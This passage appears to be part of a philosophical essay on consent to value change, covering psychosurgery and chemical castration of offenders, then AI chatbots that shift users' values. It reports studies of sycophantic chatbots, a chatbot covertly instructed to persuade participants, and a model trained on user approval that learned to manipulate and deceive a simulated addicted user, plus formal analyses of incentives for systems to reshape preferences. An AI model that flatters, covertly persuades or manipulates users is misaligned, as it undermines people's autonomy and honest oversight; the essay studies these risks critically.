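They considered capacity, knowledge and voluntariness in turn. Years in an institution where staff make most everyday decisions had weakened detainees' ability to make serious ones. Nobody knew enough about the operation's risks and benefits to inform them properly. A man whose release may depend on pleasing the staff is under pressure even if nobody threatens him.

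The point about knowledge would be too strict as a general rule, because people can knowingly accept uncertain risks, but it was much stronger for an irreversible brain operation with doubtful benefits. The point about capacity is also broad, since it might stop long-term detainees from agreeing to any major treatment. The judges avoided this by limiting their ruling to experimental psychosurgery, and said that detainees might one day be able to consent to it if it became an accepted procedure.

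The point about voluntariness fits Doe's case best. He had no release date, so he could reasonably think surgery was his only way out, and he withdrew his consent once he had another. His withdrawal strongly suggests that detention had produced his consent, but doesn't prove it, because he may also have learned more about the risks during the case.

### Drugs that lower sexual drive

The drug treatment proposed in Detroit as an alternative to surgery is now in regular use. Doctors in some prisons in England and Wales prescribe cyproterone acetate and similar hormonal drugs to men who have committed sexual offences, though most patients instead take antidepressants such as fluoxetine, which are in the same class as citalopram and can reduce sexual preoccupation. Treatment with the hormonal drugs, which are stronger, is often called chemical castration, although the effects usually wear off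 within weeks of stopping. Side effects of these drugs can include breast growth, brittle bones and suicidal thoughts.

The drugs weaken a man's desire but don't necessarily change his opinion of it. If he sees nothing wrong with his attraction to children, the drugs may make him safer without making him care more about children.

Countries differ on whether offenders may refuse chemical castration. Lok (2026), in *What is chemical castration?*, reports that South Korea introduced compulsory treatment for up to 15 years in 2011, and Indonesia introduced it for up to two years in 2020. Poland and Russia also have mandatory schemes, and several American states have laws for repeat or severe offenders. Britain, Denmark and Germany offer voluntary treatment. Since 2023, Thai law has allowed offenders to leave prison early if they consent to injections. In September 2026, Singapore's home affairs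 minister said the government might consider chemical castration if there was evidence that it worked.

The British service began at Whatton prison in 2009. Winder, Grubin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Medical Management of Problematic Sexual Arousal for People With a Sexual Conviction* that patients can stop the medication at any time, and that neither courts nor parole boards can require it. Its main aim is the patient's own wellbeing, and a lower risk to others is a secondary benefit.

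Politicians have been more interested in public protection. The South China Morning Post reported that in May 2025 the justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told parliament she was exploring whether treatment could be mandatory. Her successor, David Lammy, announced an expansion of voluntary treatment to 20 prisons in the north of England, according to Scottish Legal News' *UK government to expand chemical castration trial for sex offenders*.

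The Guardian reported in *Thousands of sex offenders in England and Wales could get chemical castration* (2026) that, by August 2026, ministers were reconsidering the plan to explore compulsion but still wanted to expand voluntary use. The pilot was due to grow from ten prisons to 20 in November, and a wider rollout was possible from December 2028. Lievesley, Hocken and colleagues (2026) report 12 existing prisons rather than ten in *Pathways to Effective Treatment for Individuals Convicted of Sexual Offences*.

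The British figures suggest that the selection problem is real but partial. Of the 139 men in the evaluation by Lievesley and colleagues, 39% were at high risk of reoffending and another 28% at very high risk, so many dangerous men volunteer. At Ashfield prison, however, a 2021 assessment found that 18% of residents were sexually preoccupied, which would be about 70 men, and only 10 had asked for medication. Some of the others may not have known about it or may have been too embarrassed to ask.

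### Whether the drugs reduce reoffending

No randomised trial has shown that modern drugs prevent sexual offences. Seven older trials were small and short, and none tested the newer hormonal drugs or antidepressants like fluoxetine. A more recent Swedish trial, which did not measure reoffending, gave 52 men with paedophilic disorder either a placebo or degarelix, a drug that rapidly lowers testosterone. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that after two weeks the average risk score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 on the drug and from 7.8 to 6.6 on placebo.

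In Britain, Winder and colleagues report that scores for sexual compulsivity fell by about 30% over three months in men taking medication, and did not change significantly in men who took none. The researchers did not assign the men at random, so those who chose medication may have been more determined to change. A randomised trial of fluoxetine was due to start collecting data in spring 2026, but its main outcome is also sexual compulsivity.

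Lok cites a South Korean study in which reoffending fell by 92% among treated offenders, though supervision may explain part of the drop. Lok also mentions a study in which testosterone surged during the first two months after treatment stopped, causing intense sexual urges, so a scheme that ends abruptly could be dangerous.

Lowering testosterone probably reduces reoffending among men who offend because of their sexual drive and who want the treatment. This only weakly supports compulsion, because an unwilling man can take other drugs to counteract the treatment, and because some men offend out of anger or a desire for control. Winder and colleagues also warn that forced treatment could add to a sense of grievance, which is linked to reoffending.

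The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *On plans to extend use of chemical castration for sex offenders* points out that the state does not ask for consent before it imprisons or quarantines people. Chemical castration without consent might therefore be permissible if its purpose is to protect the public, and perhaps even lawful in Britain. But prison does not directly alter a man's body chemistry or desires, and a doctor who injects him for other people's benefit is no longer acting mainly as his doctor. A government would at least need good evidence that the drugs prevent offences and that less intrusive measures would not, and it does not yet have that evidence.

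### Offers of earlier release

Thailand's law avoids outright compulsion by offering something in return. Whether such a deal invalidates consent depends on what would have happened without it.

Suppose Dan is serving a fair ten-year sentence with no prospect of early release. The prison tells him he can leave after seven years if he takes a drug that lowers his sexual drive. This is an offer, because it adds an option and he can still serve the ten years. Now suppose instead that the parole board has already decided to release him after seven years, but then tells him he must take the drug or serve all ten. This is a threat, because it removes the option of leaving after seven years without the drug. When he decides, Dan faces the same two choices in both cases, but he is coerced only in the second.

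The comparison has to include what a person is entitled to as well as what he expects. Doe had a right to be released without surgery, and nobody may demand something from a person in return for what he is already entitled to. This holds even though release through surgery might look like an offer to a man who expected to stay locked up.

A government could also disguise a threat as an offer. Suppose parliament raised the normal sentence from seven years to ten so that it could promise release after seven to prisoners who took the drug. Dan would be no better off than before if he accepted, and would serve three more years if he refused. Judges should therefore set sentences without considering the drug, and the deal should only remove time that a prisoner would justly have served.

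Dan's consent can be valid even if a real offer of release is too attractive to refuse, just as a cancer patient can validly consent to surgery when she has no acceptable alternative. He must be able to understand the drug's effects and weigh them against three years in prison. The danger of undue inducement is that he thinks only about getting out, so he should have time to decide and an independent doctor to talk to. Even then, his agreement permits the treatment but doesn't show that he wants the change. He might accept it just to be released, much as Victor would take the compassion pill for a tax cut.

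The same test should apply when someone withdraws from treatment. If Dan stops the injections after eight years and returns to prison for the remaining two, he serves the sentence he would have served anyway. Sending him back for five years would be a threat, unless he had committed another offence. Even two years in prison is a harsh consequence of changing his mind about a drug that is thinning his bones, so doctors should be able to end the treatment on medical grounds without his having to return to prison.

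Pressure can exist even when no official has made an offer or a threat. Parole boards in England and Wales cannot require the medication, but Winder and colleagues report that some patients wrongly believe it is a condition of their release. They cite *One a Day Keeps the Prison Away*, an interview study of men taking hormonal drugs. A man who thinks he will go back to prison if he stops is in much the same position as one whom the board has threatened. The service could correct this belief by telling every patient in writing that he may stop. But probation officers and police may still worry when a man stops, and he may have good reason to expect them to treat him differently.

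## AI systems that shift their users' values

When someone's values shift while she uses a chatbot, the change may have no clear starting point, unlike when a prisoner starts taking a drug to lower his sexual drive. Suppose Anna, who has never taken the compassion pill, asks a chatbot whether her brother is selfish for leaving her to look after their parents alone. The chatbot says yes. She asks about dozens of similar incidents over the next few months, and by the end she thinks people owe their relatives much less than she used to. She never decided to change her mind, and nobody asked her whether she wanted to.

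Advice that repeatedly favors the same view can gradually shift a person's values. If the chatbot usually agrees with Anna, she rarely has to defend her view. She also describes each quarrel with her brother from her own side, so the replies may leave out what he would have said. Eventually she may ask for the chatbot's judgment before forming her own. All of this can happen without anyone intending it, and it can happen between friends too.

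### Value judgements in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They define a conversation as distorting someone's value judgement if it moves that judgement away from the person's own values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. She knows the forest matters ecologically, but pressure in the conversation leads her, without her noticing, to think that economic needs should come first.

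The researchers could seldom tell from transcripts what a person really valued, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion, meaning how far users let the chatbot make moral judgements for them. In a mild case, a user might ask once whether it was rude to stop replying to someone after three dates, and get a firm yes. In a severe case, a user asks about her divorce, her children, her career and her money, and says she trusts the chatbot's judgement more than her own.

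According to Anthropic, severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such cases daily. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion it measured. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts they got and rarely argued with them.

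These figures are approximate because a language model did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

Sharma and colleagues counted a distortion as actual only if the user adopted a value from the conversation and later regretted or disowned it because of the chatbot's influence. If she thought the new view over and felt that it was truly hers, they treated the change as "genuine moral learning". They found no actual distortions of value judgements in the main sample, but they found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, for example when users sent messages the chatbot had written and then said "it wasn't me".

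This is not very reassuring. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they would miss a user who regretted her new values months later. A more serious problem is that the test relies on the user to object after her values have changed. If a conversation changed them so thoroughly that she was glad of it, the test could count this as learning. The researchers recognise that people can be unaware of a distortion, and compare this with losing oneself in a relationship for years. Some of their other signs of learning seem more useful, such as whether the user argued back before she changed her mind, because they concern how she reached the new view and not only whether she likes it.

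The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. The few in which users disowned a value or an action were rated much lower, as expected, since those cases were defined partly by the user's regret. Users' approval at the time is therefore poor evidence that a conversation did not change their values.

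### Experiments on agreement and persuasion

The study of Claude usually did not count a conversation as distorting if the chatbot only endorsed a value judgement the user had already expressed. But endorsement can change people too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On average, the models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although other members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong.

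In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not. On seven-point scales, people with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect.

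Cheng and colleagues asked these questions straight after the conversation, so the answers cannot show whether the effect lasted. A person can decide that she was right in one quarrel without changing her view of what people owe each other. But if she goes back to the same chatbot after every quarrel, as the participants said they were more likely to do, her general view may eventually change too.

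In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's effect on moral judgments lasted. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each wrong again afterwards, and 47 of them repeated the ratings about two weeks later.

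| Conversation | Before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts were still there after two weeks. They also appeared to have grown, but the increase was too small to be reliable. By contrast, Teng and colleagues cite research in which people stopped conforming to other people's opinions within about three days.

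However, the chatbot's arguments may not account for all of the change. The chatbot always argued against the participant's first rating, and unusually high or low ratings tend to drift back towards the middle without any argument. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this, because their average mixes high ratings with low ones. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. But participants in the neutral conversations did not discuss the wrong they had rated, so some of the change may have come from thinking about it for longer.

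The researchers conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, because they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This doesn't follow, since someone can notice that a chatbot is pushing her and still like it. It would have been better to ask participants whether they noticed. The title also overstates the result, because participants only became more lenient or stricter about particular acts, which falls short of a change in what they care about.

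There is good evidence that a conversation can change a moral judgement immediately, and some evidence that the change can last two weeks. None of these experiments followed anyone through months of ordinary use, which is how Anna's values would change.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

People also change their moral answers when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including number of dependants, years on the waiting list and past drinking. Each session had 60 choices, including six comparisons that appeared twice.

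Among the 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, answers to a repeated comparison changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. If a company asked its users a hard moral question before and after a month of chatbot conversations, a large average shift in one direction would be evidence of influence, because random changes should roughly cancel out. But if only one user's answer changed, the company could not tell whether the chatbot had influenced that user or whether the answer would have changed anyway.

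A steadier change is hard to interpret too. Some participants seemed to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and read less carefully. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, and they recommend also collecting people's reasons. The same advice applies to Anna. If she can explain why people owe their relatives less than she used to think, and would reconsider if the explanation turned out to be wrong, she has probably changed her mind rather than just drifted.

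### What users have agreed to

Nobody needs Anna's permission to argue with her, and a chatbot that honestly gives reasons on both sides doesn't need special consent either. Consent matters more when the influence works without her weighing it, or when someone hides from her that they are trying to change her values. The participants in Hong Kong signed consent forms without knowing that the chatbot would try to change their judgements, so they had not agreed to that.

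Most users have agreed only to terms of service. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) mention an experiment in which Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw, which shifted the emotions they expressed. The researchers treated users' acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent, and the journal that published the study later expressed concern about this. The concern was reasonable, since hardly anyone opening an account would have described it as agreeing to an experiment on their feelings.

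Terms of service are even less suitable for getting consent to a gradual change of values. Anna accepts them once, before she knows that she will ask about her brother, and without being told that she may come to judge him more harshly. The company could not tell her this, since it does not know what she will ask. She never has to decide later whether to let the change continue, and she may never notice it.

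A general warning would help a little, but Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. Sharma and colleagues suggest publishing comparisons of the values that different models express, so that users can choose between models. They also suggest having chatbots check in with users from time to time. Unlike the terms of service, a check-in would give Anna a moment to choose, especially if it showed her what she had said about her brother three months earlier.

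Asking a chatbot for help to change is different from having it shift one's values unasked. Suppose Anna tells the chatbot that she wants to stop snapping at her mother, and asks it to question her every Sunday for two months about how the week went. Because she has named the change, the method and an end date, her consent may be better than that of many patients. Her consent would not permit the chatbot to persuade her that her brother is to blame for her temper, just as Ben's consent to psychedelic therapy does not permit his therapist to convert him. It would also be weaker if earlier conversations had made her ashamed of her temper for no good reason.

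People who ask for moral verdicts fall in between. A woman who asks whether her husband is treating her badly wants an opinion about him, but she may not want new standards for judging marriages. She may also be in no state to think it through. About 1 in 300 of the conversations with Claude showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as suicidal thoughts or complete isolation. These people may still be able to consent, but a company should not assume that they have agreed to be influenced just because they keep asking.

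Some people object to influence without being asked about it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. About 18% opposed systems that are biased or try to influence users, and 1% wanted a system to influence them. One common reason for opposition was that people wanted to make their own decisions. The question did not mention influence, so the other 81% did not necessarily accept it. The 18% also includes people who complained only about political or cultural bias. Some respondents wanted a chatbot to validate their feelings, which could easily lead to the kind of agreement that made people less willing to apologise.

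### Avoiding influence or governing it

The simplest response to these objections would be to build systems that leave users' values alone. Kanwal and Tran think this is implausible, because anything that affects what people notice and do will also affect what they come to want. They particularly criticise a strict standard that would allow a system to act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Such a system, they argue, would often do nothing. They propose five limits on influence instead:

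1. The system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments.
2. She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
3. The system should change her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
4. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
5. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

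The limit on the size and speed of change is the most useful addition, because it does not depend on the user's approval. Suppose Anna gives the good of strangers a weight of 0.3, which would have risen to 0.32 within a year without the chatbot. If it rises to 0.42 with the chatbot, the chatbot is responsible for a shift of 0.10, whether or not she approves. But nobody can observe how Anna would have changed without the chatbot. A company could compare similar groups of people who did and did not use it, but this would reveal only the average effect, not the effect on Anna.

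The person's judgment in retrospect is a much weaker safeguard, because she would judge by preferences that the system may have changed. None of the five limits requires anyone to ask her. Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, but a designer would have to choose how much change to allow. Anna might want much less change than the designer does, or much more if she has asked for help with her temper. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a system may sometimes need to intervene against preferences that reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Such intervention may be justified, but it needs a separate argument if the person has not agreed to it.

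The two positions are closer than they seem. Any adviser will have some effect on people's values, but a company can still avoid trying to change them unless the user asks. It can also measure the side effects and reduce the ones users would object to if asked beforehand. This would give the 18% most of what they wanted without making the chatbot useless.

### The European ban on manipulation

The law protects people mainly from harmful decisions. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI, but the main ban applies only if four conditions hold:

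1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to be.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble adds that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, and that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy to which the patient has explicitly consented.

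These conditions would cover a chatbot that used deception to talk a lonely man into handing over his savings. This would be unlawful even if he had accepted the terms of service, because the Act has no exception for users who agree to them. But the Act does not give people a general right to refuse changes to their values, or require companies to ask before changing them. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment hid its purpose, but making someone half a point more lenient about a manager's favouritism is hardly significant harm.

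Anna would probably have no protection either. If the chatbot has made her think less of her brother, she may not have made any decision because of it. Even if she stopped speaking to him, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot used a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, and the chatbot may simply have agreed with her every time she complained.

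## AI systems that change the preferences they are learning

A chatbot might agree with all of Anna's complaints because its developers trained it to give replies that users like. Such a system is a value learner, meaning it infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback and acts on the result. If its actions also change those people, it will later learn from people it has already changed.

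Suppose a service recommends articles to Anna, and she reads six in ten of the ones about selfish relatives. It shows her more of them, she grows suspicious of her family, and a month later she reads eight in ten. The service now predicts her choices better, partly because she has become easier to predict. Nobody can tell from her reading record whether the service discovered a taste or created one. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* treats this as a case of reward tampering, interfering with the signal that scores a system, which can happen without anyone planning it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss how hard it is to define and measure manipulation that a system's designers never intended.

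People's behaviour can also be a poor guide to what they enjoy. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, reports that people followed over time sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A system that measured enjoyment only by use would register an increase.

### Adding a changing person to the model

Most training methods do not account for this possibility. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that common methods assume a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, represents human preferences well. One fixed function cannot represent Anna's preferences both before and after her month of articles.

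Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state and the system receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a person who can change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

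- S, the possible states of the world
- A, the actions the system can take
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, each written θ
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the value that a person in cognitive state θ puts on that action and its result

The fourth part lets an action change the person as well as the world. The fifth lets the same action have two values, one for each outlook. If a single policy is best by every reward function the person could have, it doesn't matter which function the system uses. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, because someone has to decide whose ratings count. Expected utility theory has the same gap when Anna has two utility functions.

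A cognitive state includes a person's values, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they would rate what the system does, because existing methods for learning preferences can't reliably separate these. A change in θ might therefore mean that Anna has new values, or only that she is tired or has come to believe something false. *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs* models beliefs separately and finds that a system learning from feedback may have an incentive to tamper with them.

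### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural outlook. With that outlook, he rates being shown the theories at −100, and he does not want to be shown them even if he later comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he rates being shown more at +100.

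Suppose the system's score at each step is Bob's rating at that moment. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each of the others:

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

If Bob gives 0 to being left alone, converting him scores higher whenever H is greater than 2. Over ten steps, converting him scores 800. A small reward for leaving him alone would not change which option scores higher. If he gave 10 to each step in which he was left alone, leaving him alone for three steps would score 30, while converting him would score 100.

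Bob is satisfied for nine steps out of ten. To conclude from this that the system has served him well, we have to assume that 100 points from the believer are worth as much as 100 from his natural self. His natural self could protest by changing his −100 to −10,000, but the believer could then raise his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a case in which a person prefers to be left alone under both of her outlooks, but the system still influences her. Under the first, she rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Under the second, she rates them 25 and 20. Influencing her moves her to the second outlook, where both ratings are higher. Over ten steps, leaving her alone scores 50, while influencing her for nine steps and leaving her alone for the last scores 185. A defender could say that she is better off at 20 than at 5, but this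 assumes that the two outlooks share a scale, and her own ratings don't support overruling her.

### The reluctant poet

One remedy is to judge everything by the person's first outlook, so that the system gains nothing by shifting them to one that rates it more highly. This protects Bob if he starts with his natural outlook. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, however, the system's best policy is to keep showing him the theories and to convert him again if he stops believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their more ordinary example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie likes while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. It then encourages those habits, although he might have come to question them.

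The first outlook can even give an AI system a reason to change a person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Judged by his present ambition, the assistant's best policy is to turn him into a poet and keep him writing. Derek then finds that he hates the life, and by his new outlook he rates every step of it at −10. After a hundred steps his ratings total −1,000, even though the assistant pursued the ambition he started with.

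Derek's assistant gains nothing from his new preferences and ignores them. It still changes him, because the kind of life he wanted changes people. Designing a system to ignore preference change therefore doesn't stop the system from causing it.

### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings count. The table shows the best policy for Bob and Derek under each.

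| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Favours creating a self that gives higher ratings |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a believer | Pushes him into poetry | Can lock in early views or produce a miserable later self |
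| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Gives up on helping him improve on his natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how he changes | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Rules out helpful influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, unless he already believes | Pushes him into poetry | Still allows quick influence and makes the system less capable |
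| Privileged reward | Those of one outlook the designer considers correct | Depends on the outlook | Depends on the outlook | Someone has to pick the outlook |
| ParetoUD | Those of every outlook he could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Carroll and colleagues think that several existing methods resemble the riskier rows. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare replies after reading them, which is closer to final reward. A reply can do better in such a comparison by flattering the reader or leaving out an awkward fact. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can tell a person's cognitive state.

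Final reward is intuitively appealing because people often judge best with hindsight. Another invented user, Alice, has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than keeping her on a diet. Alice would end up sincerely content and eating fast food without guilt, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

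The last row combines two tests. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if every outlook the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one outlook without making it worse for another. This can work when the outlooks broadly agree. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but both outlooks rate staying undecided as worst, so the system may encourage either career.

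Anna's compassion pill fails the test because she now rates taking it at 40 and refusing it at 60. An intervention fails if the person would reject it under any reachable outlook, including one that they would be ashamed of, so an addict's craving could block a treatment that he asked for when sober. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may be the only policy that passes in many settings, which would make a system much less helpful. Still, leaving people's values alone may be a reasonable starting point for a system that millions use without having thought about its influence on them.

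### When influence is part of every best policy

To say that a system influenced Anna, one has to compare her with the Anna who would have existed without it. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of inaction as the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would under inaction. If π* is any best policy and ξ^θ is the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through, the condition is:

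P(ξ^θ | π*) ≠ P(ξ^θ | inaction)

Because the definition requires every one of the best policies to influence her, there is no incentive in this sense if one of them does not, although a system might still follow one that does. The definition also counts side effects, so an objective that rewarded a system for acting at random would create an influence incentive if random actions happened to change people.

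The baseline is hard to define in practice. A news app has to show something, so its designers must decide what counts as doing nothing.

Bob's case suggests that influence becomes more attractive as a system plans further ahead, and Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. The theorem applies when a person has two possible outlooks and cannot return to the first after leaving it, and when the result of each action is certain. Suppose the system can get a higher average reward per step after changing the person's outlook than it can without changing it. Then, if the system uses real-time ratings and plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy changes the person's outlook.

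This is because the loss from changing her is limited, while the gain continues. Suppose Anna rates an assistant's help at 6 a day, and would rate it at 7 if she were less demanding. Making her less demanding takes unwelcome persuasion, which lowers her ratings by a total of 100 points. The higher ratings make up for that loss 100 days after the persuasion ends, and every later day is a net gain. A gain of a tenth of a point a day would also be enough, given about three years. Unlike the people in the theorem, Anna could become demanding again, but the same calculation applies for as long as the change lasts.

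Shortening the system's planning horizon helps limit influence that takes many steps. A system that plans only five steps ahead cannot carry out a twenty-step plan, and it may not have time to make up for any reward it gives up at first. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes readers trust the service less tomorrow, and a system that plans only for today will use it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. A longer horizon, however, might make it worthwhile for the system to get users into addictive habits, which take many steps to establish.

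It can also be unclear how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender might pick one video at a time, always the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, while its engineers keep retraining it on the sessions its own choices produced. Carroll and colleagues show that if its predictions are accurate enough, this procedure converges on the policy that a system planning the whole session would have found, even though the engineers might honestly describe the recommender as short-sighted.

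### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

These deliberately simple examples show what the best policy would be, but not that training finds it. Experiments on language models give some evidence that training can find similar policies. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) describes work with Marcus Williams and others in which researchers further trained a safety-trained chatbot to earn a thumbs-up from users. The ratings rose, but in rare cases the chatbot learned to manipulate or deceive people. One of the users was Pedro, whose methamphetamine addiction appeared in the chatbot's memory of him.

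The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what the training can teach a chatbot, but not how often it would fool real people. The rarity of the behaviour is not very reassuring, because a company that checked average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss what happened to Pedro.

The experiments also come closer to showing that a system can exploit a person's outlook than that it can create the outlook that rewards it, as Bob's system does. Pedro already had his addiction, so a chatbot that told him what he wanted to hear would be exploiting an outlook it had found. Researchers would need to follow people for long enough to see whether a system trained on their approval had changed what they approved of, and the studies of real users described earlier have barely begun to do this.

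### Learning that a system can rig

One could repair the learning process instead of changing the objective. *Reward function learning: the value function* contrasts looking up what is right on a read-only list with learning it through a process that the learner's actions can affect. Suppose a system has to learn whether Anna would rather spend her Sundays with her parents or at a charity, and the charity is easier to arrange. If the system shows her photographs of hungry children before asking, she will answer "the charity" more often.

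A learning process is riggable if the system can push its expected conclusion in a chosen direction in this way. Besides favouring an easy answer, a system that rigs its learning may accept a result that is certain to be worse under every reward function it is considering, because it can arrange to be judged by the one that gives the highest scores. The person who rated being left alone at 5 and then at 25 had the same problem.

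*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes a stricter standard, and no system can rig a process that meets it. Roughly, the system must be learning about something that was settled before it acted, so its actions can affect how soon it finds the answer but not what the answer is. For example, if Anna had written her wishes in a sealed letter, the system could choose when to open the letter but could not edit it.

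Deciding what to put in the letter is difficult. It could contain Anna's initial values, or a prediction of the values she would have developed without the system. But these are the initial and natural judges from the table, and both would push Derek into poetry. Making the learning process tamper-proof prevents a system from choosing its own judge, but the remaining judge may still be a bad one, or may not approve of being changed.

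### Two people with the same numbers

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she does not want a nudge. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it.

Carroll and colleagues give Diana's case the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Each person objects to one action beforehand and approves of it afterwards, and the ratings follow the same pattern. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would be appalled by what the system does to Bob. A rule that looks only at the states, actions and ratings can't distinguish the two cases, so it must either allow both interventions, which lets the system turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or forbid both, which leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues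 do not insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

One reply is that the model leaves too much out. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but doubt that anyone could record everything relevant for a system that deals with all of a person's interests, from hobbies to politics. They are probably right, but adding two missing facts would still do much to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Bob's new outlook presumably depends on false beliefs, while Diana's depends on having gone for a run. And Diana may have installed the trainer because she wanted to be nudged, whereas nobody asked Bob whether he wanted to be influenced.

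### Giving the model a place for consent

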